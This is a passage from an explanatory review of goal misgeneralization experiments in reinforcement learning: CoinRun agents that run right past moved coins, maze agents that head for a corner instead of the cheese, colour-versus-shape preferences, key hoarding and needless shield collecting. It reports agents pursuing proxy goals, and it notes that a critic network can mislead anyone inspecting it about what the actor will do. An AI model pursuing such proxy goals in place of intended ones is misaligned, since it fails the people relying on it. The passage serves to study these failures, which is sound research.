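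The agent clearly kept its skills after the change, since it got past the obstacles in test levels it had never seen. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps using the agent's recent experience. The network had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image, and the agent could not remember a coin once it was out of view.

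Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that did have a memory. They did ten training runs from different random starting points, kept the best-performing version from each, and tested it on 1,000 episodes. They placed the coin at horizontal positions spaced 10 percent of the level's length apart, dropping it onto the first solid surface below. Their agents also went to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

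The replication also used far more levels, almost 100 million of them, compared with Koch and colleagues' 100,000. This made no apparent difference to the learned goal. However much the platforms and monsters varied, the coin was at the right-hand end every time, so none of those levels could teach an agent to tell the two goals apart. (Agents that trained with the coin in varying positions did learn to go for it.)

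Shah and colleagues published videos in which the agent reaches the end of the level and stays there until the episode times out, with a reward of zero. They label these videos as cherry-picked, but the randomly selected videos on a companion page, *CoinRun videos*, show the same behaviour.

### Does the coin influence the agent at all?

Making the coin invisible is one way to tell whether an agent heads for it or only touches it by accident. The agent can still run into the coin and collect the reward, but the sight of it can no longer affect the agent's path.

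The two teams' invisible-coin comparisons seem to disagree. Shah and colleagues found that their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, and concluded that any reward came from hitting the coin by chance. Koch and colleagues, in the later version of their paper, found less goal misgeneralization with a visible coin than in their invisible-coin baseline, which suggests that the coin still somewhat attracted their agent.

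The teams measured slightly different things, though. Shah and colleagues averaged the reward. Koch and colleagues counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and they classed episodes in which it died or got stuck separately, as capability failures. One measure can change while the other stays the same. Suppose that in 100 levels with an invisible coin, an agent collects 40 coins, dies or gets stuck 10 times, and runs to the end without the coin 50 times. If making the coin visible confuses the agent a little, it might still collect 40 coins but die or get stuck 20 times and run to the end without the coin 40 times. Misgeneralization as Koch and colleagues measured it would fall by a fifth, but the average reward wouldn't change.

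These numbers are invented, but they show that both findings could be true of a single agent. They also show that "less misgeneralization" doesn't necessarily mean the agent is more drawn to the coin. For instance, an agent might react to an unexpected coin by hesitating near a monster, without ever heading for the coin.

The different algorithms or the different ways of placing the coin might also explain the disagreement. If the coin usually lies on the floor along the agent's route, a weak attraction to it would have little effect on the score, because the agent would usually collect the coin anyway. Memory seems an unlikely explanation, since it should make it easier to go back for a coin that is no longer in view, yet the agents with memory showed no sign of attraction to the coin.

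Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report a third set of results in *CoinRun*. Armstrong and one other member of the team worked at Aligned AI, a company with a proprietary method for correcting this kind of failure. The team first trained a standard agent following Langosco and colleagues' recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A baseline policy that learned nothing and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got the coin in 55.50 percent.

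The gap of 3.63 percentage points is much too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. It has at least two possible causes. The trained agent may be slightly drawn to the coin, or it may just survive longer and so pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends accounts for the whole gap. They also describe an episode in which the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall, apparently indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

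Armstrong and colleagues' baseline can't show whether seeing the coin helps the trained agent collect it, because the baseline is a less skilful player. Making the coin invisible is a better control, since it removes only the sight of the coin and leaves the agent's skills unchanged. Shah and colleagues' result, which uses this control, is therefore the best evidence. It also averages over ten training runs, though the average could hide a run in which the coin mattered. Seeing the coin does little or nothing to help these agents collect it, but it could still affect their behaviour in some other way.

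### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

Getting to the end of the level could mean reaching the wall that closes it off, or just going right for as long as possible. Both goals lead to the same place in ordinary levels, and even in levels where only the coin has moved. To tell them apart, Langosco's team changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it.

| Situation | "Get the coin" | "Go to the wall" | "Go right" |
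|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | Ends at the far right | Ends at the far right | Ends at the far right |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin moved, permeable wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

How far the agents strayed differed between the two parts that PPO trains together, the *actor* and the *critic*. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates future reward from the same image the actor receives. During training, PPO uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, although it shares most of its network with the actor.

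Because the coin is the only reward in CoinRun, the critic's estimate has a simple interpretation. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of another CoinRun agent, describes it as the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it will take. In symbols, the value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[0.999^{T}R\right]$$

where $R$ is 10 if the agent goes on to collect the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ is the number of steps until then. If the coin is certain but 100 steps away, the value is about 9.05. It rises towards 10 as the agent approaches.

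In training, the agent approached the coin and the wall together, so a critic that detected the wall could predict the reward as accurately as one that detected the coin. To test which the critic had learned to detect, Koch and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage.

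The critic's estimate of future reward is badly wrong in the test levels. It is highest when the agent has run past the coin and is standing at the far wall, where the agent will get no reward.

The team also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin did. They are cautious about this result because such maps are hard to interpret, and they allow that the coin might still have been somewhat important. The comparison of 950 images is more convincing, but it too is about averages and could have missed a small effect.

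So the critic's version of the goal was roughly "be at the wall". If the actor had learned the same goal, it would have stopped at the permeable wall or gone back to it after stepping through. Instead, it went through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, which is enough to be fairly sure that this agent would do so at least 97 percent of the time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, but the actor kept moving.

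Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the reward trains the critic and the critic trains the actor. The coin was always by the wall, so the critic learned to predict reward from the wall. The wall was always to the right, so the actor, which was learning to reach states the critic rated highly, learned to go right. Both proxies worked in training, but each could fail separately afterwards. The wall no longer indicated where the coin was once the coin moved, and going right was no longer a reliable proxy for reaching the wall once the wall became permeable.

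The experiment shows clearly that the actor and critic had learned different things, but less clearly that one was a proxy for the other. In PPO, the actor learns from the rewards the agent received as well as from the critic's estimates, so it may have learned "go right" as its own proxy for the coin, independently of the critic's proxy. Distinguishing between these explanations would require something like training an actor with a critic that had learned to recognize the coin.

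Whatever its cause, the disagreement between the actor and the critic matters because someone who examined only the critic could be wrong about what the agent was going to do. They might conclude that it was aiming for the wall, or for the coin if the critic had learned to value it. The team points out that an actor can pursue the wrong goal even if the critic has learned the true value of every state.

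"Go right" is a very simple goal, and close to the borderline of what counts as a goal at all. A fixed rule such as "hold down the right button and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour, and Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, which follows an even cruder rule, collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The reason to call it a goal is that the agent gets over obstacles in levels it has never seen, so it must adapt its movements to whatever is in front of it. Agents in other games can learn richer goals. In maze experiments, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between, and that these preferences were driven by the most salient features of the training goal.

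### How much reward did the agents lose?

Armstrong and colleagues report scores exact enough to calculate an outcome loss, which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the baseline. One candidate for the best policy is the company's corrected agent, which got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

The corrected agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward, and the method then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person would choose between them by looking at an example image of each. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the test levels on the reward for getting the coin. A cautious version, which skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two rewards, got the coin 65.42 percent of the time. The method is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it works, but here it only has to supply an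 agent that goes for the coin. That agent probably isn't the best possible player, so a perfect score of 100 percent is also worth trying as a comparison.

The baseline could be either the policy that always goes right or an agent that does nothing, which we can assume gets no coins. The standard agent's loss for each baseline is as follows.

| Best policy | Baseline | Outcome loss |
|---|---|---|
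| Corrected agent (71.70%) | Always goes right (55.50%) | 0.78 |
| Perfect player (100%) | Always goes right (55.50%) | 0.92 |
| Corrected agent (71.70%) | Does nothing (0%) | 0.18 |
| Perfect player (100%) | Does nothing (0%) | 0.41 |

Depending on the baseline, the same agent in the same levels therefore lost either less than a fifth of the possible gain or nearly all of it. Both descriptions are fair. The agent did much better than it would have by standing still, because running right often leads to coins. But it did only slightly better than a policy that presses buttons at random and never goes left, and by that standard almost nothing it had learned about the game helped it get coins that had moved.

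These losses also depend on where the researchers put the coin. A simplified version of the game makes this easier to see. Suppose that the agent always reaches the end of the level, that the best policy collects every coin, and that the baseline does nothing. Let $m$ be the share of levels in which the coin is away from the end, and let $h$ be the chance that the agent touches such a coin on its way past. The agent misses a coin only if the coin has moved and the agent fails to bump into it, so its loss is

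$$L=m(1-h)$$

The same agent with the same goal can have a loss of 0 or 1, depending on where the coins are. In ordinary levels, $m$ is 0 and so is the loss. If every coin has moved but lies in a narrow passage the agent can't avoid, $h$ is 1 and the loss is still 0. If every coin sits on a ledge off the agent's route, the loss is 1.

Random placement falls between these extremes, at a point that depends on seemingly trivial details. If Shah and colleagues' range of positions covers the whole level, the coin's usual place is one of eleven equally likely values, so the two goals can't be distinguished in about 9 percent of such levels. Dropping the coin onto solid ground also makes it more likely to lie where the character will run. In this simplified game, the agent's loss is about 0.45 if it touches half of the moved coins and about 0.82 if it touches one in ten.

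A baseline that also runs right removes most of this dependence, because it bumps into the same coins. If the baseline and the agent had the same chance of touching a coin, the agent's loss would be 1 wherever the coins were, as long as some coins were avoidable. So the losses of 0.78 and 0.92 better measure how little the agent was aiming for the coin, while 0.18 and 0.41 better describe how much its mistake reduced its performance in those particular levels.

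These percentages are not directly comparable with Langosco and colleagues' results. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from those in the earlier paper, and that one of its authors confirmed to them that it used a different baseline.

CoinRun also limits how bad the result can be. No event in the game carries a negative reward, so however competently an agent pursues the wrong goal, it can't score below 0, the same score as an agent that does nothing.

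### Was it a near miss?

The behavioural distance is zero in ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same spot. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent heads for the wrong target nearly every time, and the distance approaches 1. Scores hide much of this distance because the agent still collects some coins by accident. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the scores of the standard and corrected agents differed by 12.6 percentage points, so their results must have differed in at least 12.6 percent of levels, but they were probably aiming for different things in most levels.

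How far the agents strayed conceptually depends on how one describes what the designers wanted. In OpenAI's paper, the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and training never separated the coin from the end. If the point of the game is to finish the level safely, the agents strayed only slightly. They could cross unfamiliar ground, avoid monsters and reach the end, and their only mistake was to ignore the coin when it no longer marked the end. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level.

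The other reading starts from the reward, which the agent received only for collecting the coin. On this reading, the learned goal leaves out the coin, which is a larger error than getting a detail wrong, such as which coins to collect or when. The agent instead pursues a direction that correlated with the coin's location, and will bounce against a wall with the coin in plain sight. This is what we would expect in a small game if learned goals diverge grossly from intended ones.

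The permeable wall favours the second reading, because an agent whose goal was to finish the level should have stopped where the level ended, and this one never did. The goal that best predicts its behaviour is "go right". One could reply that the end of the level was never defined for an agent that can pass through the wall, and that such an agent would naturally explore further right. But then "finish the level" only describes what the agent happened to achieve while a wall was in its way.

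## How far did the maze agents stray from reaching the cheese?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a game in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. For one agent, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and afterwards the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another agent trained with the cheese in a slightly larger region around the corner. It usually went for cheese in other parts of the maze too, but often passed it by when it was far away. In a variant of the game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line, which isn't obviously a mistake.

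### The maze and the two cheese agents

A program generates each maze, which can measure from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and its network receives an image of the whole maze at every step. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else changes the score. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

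In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents on restricted versions, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. The two most relevant here are the *corner agent*, whose cheese was always in the top-right square, and the *region agent*, whose cheese could be on any free square of the top-right 5-by-5 region. The team trained both with PPO and the same kind of memoryless network it used for its CoinRun agent.

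When the team put the cheese in random places, the corner agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner. As in CoinRun, nothing in training had distinguished the intended goal of reaching the cheese from the learned goal of reaching the corner.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found the same failure in a simpler maze game of their own, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, their agents still scored well at reaching the corner. The failure persisted when a few training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, and it disappeared only when such mazes made up about a tenth of the total.

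In the region agent's training, the cheese could be a few squares from the corner, so a mouse that simply went to the corner square would often have failed. To do well, the agent had to respond to the cheese, at least when it was nearby. But it never had to go for cheese far from the corner, and a rule such as "go to the top-right region, then look for the cheese" would have earned full reward.

### What the region agent does when the routes part

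In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the region agent in 10,000 random mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They kept only mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, and dropped any with the cheese inside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

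This figure is better evidence of what the agent was aiming for than the CoinRun scores, which included coins collected by accident. In a maze without loops, a mouse heading for the corner can't reach cheese down another branch without leaving its route. Some mice may have found the cheese by wandering, since the agent picks its moves partly at random, but that is unlikely to explain 71 percent.

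Mini and colleagues then tried to predict which mazes the agent would fail in. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Here the outcome is whether the mouse reaches the cheese:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0-b_1d_1-b_2d_2-b_3d_3$$

The three measurements are $d_1$, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square; $d_2$, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese; and $d_3$, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ were all positive, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

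Predictions based on the three distances were correct in 82.4 percent of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese would be correct in 71.4 percent, so using the distances eliminates a little over a third of the errors. The agent's choice is therefore far from random, but the distances leave much of it unexplained.

The regression gives some evidence against the idea that the agent always seeks the cheese and just gets lost more often on longer routes. The most useful of the three measurements was the distance from the cheese to the corner, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese, that distance shouldn't matter after accounting for the distance from the decision square to the cheese.

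Mini and colleagues also conclude that seeing the cheese nearby attracts the agent, even when the walls make the route long. The evidence for this is weaker. Straight-line distance and number of steps are strongly correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The researchers say they are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

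The pattern was not peculiar to one agent. Mini and colleagues found broadly similar results in the agents whose cheese region measured from 3 by 3 up to 15 by 15. The agents trained with the cheese in the top-right square or the top-right 2-by-2 region were the exceptions, because they didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region at all. (Langosco and colleagues likewise found that agents generalized better as the region grew.)

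### What happens inside the network

An agent might pass by the cheese because its network fails to detect it, or because something else outweighs it. To find out which, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the region agent's network, made up of 128 grids of numbers called channels, each 16 by 16. The grids roughly preserve the layout of the image, so a large number in the top left of a channel usually reflects something in the top left of the maze.

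The team moved the cheese around, watched how the network's activations changed, and found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affect what the mouse does, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze.

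Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move still changed 11 percent of the time. So the channels convey where the cheese is, but they also carry some other information.

Another measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the swap shifted the probabilities of the moves by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels instead shifted them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. But most squares in a maze offer no real choice of move, so the average could easily hide a large effect at the few that do.

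The team could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one of the 11 channels to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places close to the route from the bottom left to the top right. Placing real cheese somewhere attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

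It's debatable whether these channels are part of a goal. They may just represent where the cheese is, in which case editing them gives the agent a false belief but doesn't change its goal. This distinction matters less for how far the agent strayed, because either way the network has machinery that detects the cheese and moves the mouse towards it. So the agent hasn't replaced the cheese with the corner, as the corner agent has.

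A further experiment suggests that the mouse's tendencies to head for the cheese and for the corner are at least partly separate. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's numbers for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the layer's numbers while the mouse ran through the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. They calculated a similar "top-right" difference by comparing a maze with a version that had a path reaching further into the corner. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects.

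Each control worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek the cheese more, and subtracting the top-right difference didn't make it seek the corner less. The experiment therefore doesn't show two neatly separate goals that can each be strengthened or weakened.

Later work on the same network traced part of the failure to individual channels near its output. High values in one channel acted as a signal to go up. When the cheese was in the training region and this channel was high, the way to the cheese was almost always up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 percent of the mazes where the channel was high, but it usually didn't find the cheese. A similar channel acted as a signal to go right. At decision squares where it was high, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time, although the cheese was in that direction only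 33 percent of the time.

Setting the "go up" channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 percent in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This was a favourable test, because a mouse that starts at the bottom and needs to end there has little use for a signal to go up. Still, in 42 percent of the mazes the mouse failed both with and without the change, so this channel accounts for only part of the problem.

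These results suggest a simple mechanism, though nobody has confirmed it for the whole network. Many channels each contribute to movement in some direction, the final layers add up the contributions, and the mouse goes in the direction with the largest total. Nearly all the channels pointed to the cheese in training, but in other mazes some point to the cheese and others to the corner.

### An agent with two goals

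The region agent seeks the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending on where the cheese is, so it has no single wrong goal to compare with the intended one. Even describing it as having two goals is only approximate, because in some mazes it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

A reasonable summary of the agent's behaviour is "go to the cheese, unless it is far from you and from the top-right corner, in which case head for the corner". This rule adds an unintended condition but keeps the intended object, and it is much closer to the intended goal than "go to the corner" is. The agent also pursued the cheese well beyond what its training had required, since the rule "go to the top-right region, then look for the cheese" would have failed in most of the 5,239 mazes.

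A single test can make an agent like this seem to have strayed slightly or greatly from the intended goal, and neither result would be false. Someone who tested it only in large mazes with the cheese in the bottom right might conclude that it pursued little except the top right corner, while someone who put the cheese near that corner would find almost nothing wrong.

The mixture may have arisen because the agent first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese, without fully losing the earlier habit. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed similar stages in a grid without inner walls. In one of their experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent began by moving up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left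 region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese.

The middle stage resembles the region agent, which is somewhat drawn to the cheese but goes to the corner by default. The agent in the open grid moved past this stage because its training included cheese in every part of the grid. The region agent had no such reason to change. Its cheese was always near the corner during training, so a leftover tendency to go there reduced its reward little, if at all.

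### The yellow gem and the red line

In the cheese mazes, the agent had to choose between an object and a place, but Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that had to choose between an object's color and its shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then tested it in mazes that instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out those where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

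Whether this is an error depends on the intended goal. When the cheese moved, the rewarded object was still in the maze, and the corner agent ignored it. Here the rewarded object is gone, and the agent can only choose something that resembles it in one respect. The training reward doesn't determine which resemblance matters. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

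The agent was wrong 89 percent of the time if the designers wanted lines, and 11 percent of the time if they wanted yellow things. If they wanted only yellow lines, both objects were worthless. The experiment shows that training left open whether the agent should pursue lines or yellow things, and that the agent chose yellow things fairly consistently. It doesn't show that this choice was wrong, because nobody had specified which goal was intended.

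The 89 percent is also weaker evidence of the agent's preference than it seems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the gem about 20 percent of the time and the red line about half of the time, so the agent often had no red line in its image to prefer.

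It's possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose an agent has no preference between the two objects. It picks either with equal probability when it can see both or neither, and otherwise goes to the one it can see. With the gem visible 80 percent of the time and the line 50 percent, it would reach the gem first in

$$0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-0.5)=0.65$$

or 65 percent of mazes. The actual 89 percent is well above this, even allowing for the small number of trials, so the agent probably did favour the gem. But the proper comparison is with something like 65 percent, not 50.

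### Colour, shape and luck

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove these problems. They used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Each agent took the same 1,000 tests.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated competently. Agents with the same training and reward had learned different goals by chance.

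The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line on a black background using either the red values or the green ones.

| Object | In the red values | In the green values |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
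| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green values can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem, and would do so even if it had learned to prefer lines to gems. It may go to a green line just as readily, so "reach yellow things" would be the wrong description of its goal, even though its choice looks like a preference for colour over shape.

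Tests on black backgrounds partly support this account. Roughly as many agents preferred red lines as green ones, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for green lines over red ones explained 56 percent of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This relationship is fairly strong, but weaker than the researchers had expected.

Other results don't fit as well. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape too. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the image's red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

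The large number of runs also revealed rare agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A team that trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it. Langosco and colleagues report that their main results held across several random seeds, which is good evidence about the typical agent but not about unusual ones.

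### The maze agents on the three measures

The corner agent's goal is far from the intended one, because it seeks the corner instead of the cheese. In mazes with a decision square, the two goals nearly always lead to different choices, so its behavioural distance is close to 1. Its outcome loss compared with an agent that does nothing is also close to 1 in these mazes, because it goes to the corner and gets no reward. Langosco and colleagues don't give an exact score for these mazes.

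For the region agent, both numbers are about 0.29 if every failure to reach the cheese counts as choosing the corner. Unlike in CoinRun, the choice of baseline makes little difference to the loss, because a mouse that always goes to the corner would earn almost nothing in these mazes, just like one that stands still.

| Agent | Conceptual distance | Behavioural distance when the goals conflict | Outcome loss compared with doing nothing |
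|---|---|---|---|
| Corner agent | Far: a place replaces the cheese | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Region agent | Near: seeks the cheese, but often not when it is far away | About 0.29 | About 0.29 |
| Yellow-line agent, if lines were intended | Colour replaces shape | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Yellow-line agent, if yellow things were intended | None apparent | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The yellow-line figures are based on the assumptions that the first object the agent reaches decides the episode and that the agent could always see both objects, which it couldn't. Against a baseline that picks one of the two objects at random, the loss would be about 1.8 if the intended goal was lines and 0.2 if it was yellow objects, so the agent did much worse than chance at reaching lines and much better at reaching yellow objects.

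The two cheese agents do better over mazes in general, because the routes to the corner and the cheese often don't conflict. Mini and colleagues kept 5,239 of their 10,000 random mazes. If both agents reached the cheese in all the others, the loss over the full set would be about 0.15 for the region agent and 0.52 for the corner agent. The corner agent's loss would be somewhat higher if it also missed cheese that was near the corner but off its route.

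## How far did the gridworld agents that collect keys, shields and trees stray?

Three gridworld agents overdid something useful. One collected more keys than it had chests to open, another kept picking up shields after the last monster had gone, and a third cut down trees until none were left. These learned goals are closer in content to the intended ones than the maze agent's goal of reaching the corner, which gains it nothing once the cheese has moved. The three agents' losses range from about one percent of the reward to all of it.

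### More keys than chests

In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built a version by adapting Heist, a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Half the chests had to stay shut, so the agent's reward depended on how many keys it found, and it hardly needed to search for chests. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless and the agent needed to look for chests instead.

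The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Its goal had to include chests to some extent, because an agent that never visited one would have earned nothing in training. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could ignore the coin completely and still earn full reward. Barnett had expected a more extreme failure, in which the key-collecting agent would spend all its time in the new levels on keys and get no reward.

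The goal "collect all the keys, then open the chests" fits most of this behaviour about as well, and would mean that the agent has the right end but a wasteful way of reaching it. It doesn't fit the occasional episodes in which the agent left the remaining chests shut and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the image. A goal of having keys doesn't explain these episodes either, because the agent already had them. They do fit a goal of going to whatever looks like a key. They could also be called a lapse in skill, in which the agent mistakes the display for part of the maze. In training it probably used most keys soon after finding them, so it would seldom have seen many of them in the corner.

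### What the extra keys cost

A detour for a useless key costs the agent only time. Langosco and colleagues used the same discount here as in CoinRun, 0.999 per step. If the agent wastes 40 steps on useless keys before it opens the last chest, that chest keeps

$$0.999^{40}\approx 0.96$$

or 96 percent of its value. In a level with three chests where only the last one is late, the loss over the whole level is a little over 1 percent. With a discount of 0.99, the last chest would keep only 67 percent of its value. With no discount, the detour would cost nothing unless the episode ended first.

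The agent loses much more in episodes where it chases its own inventory, because a chest it never opens is worth nothing, whatever the discount rate. If this happens in a share $q$ of episodes and leaves a share $u$ of the chests shut each time, the outcome loss is about $qu$ compared with an agent that does nothing. If it happened in one episode in ten and left half the chests shut, the loss would be 0.05, about four times the loss from the detour in the three-chest example.

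The scores point to a larger loss than either of these sums. Langosco and colleagues found a much lower average reward in the levels with many keys than in training. If they only swapped the numbers of keys and chests, the best possible reward stayed the same, since $n$ keys with $2n$ chests and $2n$ keys with $n$ chests both allow $n$ openings. But the chests are further apart in the test levels, so part of the drop may come from the extra time that even an agent with the intended goal would need to reach them.

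Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game, and their version gives better evidence. Their ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. After standard training, agents scored well in the ordinary levels but poorly in the test levels, where they still did well on the proxy goal. This continued until about a tenth of the training levels had more keys than chests. Each agent had 512 steps, so collecting too many keys can reduce reward even when the agent has plenty of time.

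Measuring the loss exactly requires knowing the best possible score for each level, which is hard to estimate from play in this game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using the highest score the agent had reached on each level. This estimate was unreliable because, with only three chests in the maze, agents rarely reached a high score by luck. One training method that relied on it did worse than standard training. They also calculated the true maximum with an algorithm that solves each maze.

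### Needless keys in a related game

Later work on the original Heist game found that an agent there also pursued keys it didn't need. In Heist, the agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), open the matching locks and reach a gem. The researchers put a trained agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, with the gem and each key in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

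In ordinary levels, a key means there is a lock to open, so those levels did not teach the agent to recognise when a key is unnecessary. Measured by its first choice, the agent's behavioural distance from "reach the gem by the shortest route" is at least 0.93 in this maze. The loss might still be small, because fetching three useless keys before the gem only delays the agent.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in one layer of its network. With one setting, it went to the green key first 94 percent of the time, and with another it went to the red key 52 percent of the time. It still found its way around the maze, so the change mostly affected which target it chose. In normal play, the layer's average activation rises as the agent collects things, because strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze it still has to visit. If the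 Keys and Chests agent worked similarly, every uncollected key would attract it, even with no chests left to open. But these results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training, and the maze agents trained to find cheese seem to represent their target differently.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld so that an agent's own success would put it in unfamiliar conditions. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple earns 1 point. If a monster catches the agent without a shield, the agent loses 1 point and the monster stays on the grid. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, and the score doesn't change. The monsters chase the agent and have a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn, which makes them slightly faster. The best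 policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, then on apples.

The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps in total, by which time its performance had levelled off, so the agents with short episodes had enough practice overall. But monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little practice without them.

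In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The 25-step agent then went on collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the 200-step agent. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random, which suggests they took only the shields they happened to walk over. The 25-step agent picked up shields at a higher rate, so it didn't collect all of its extra shields by accident. It could carry ten shields, though there were never more than five monsters to use them on.

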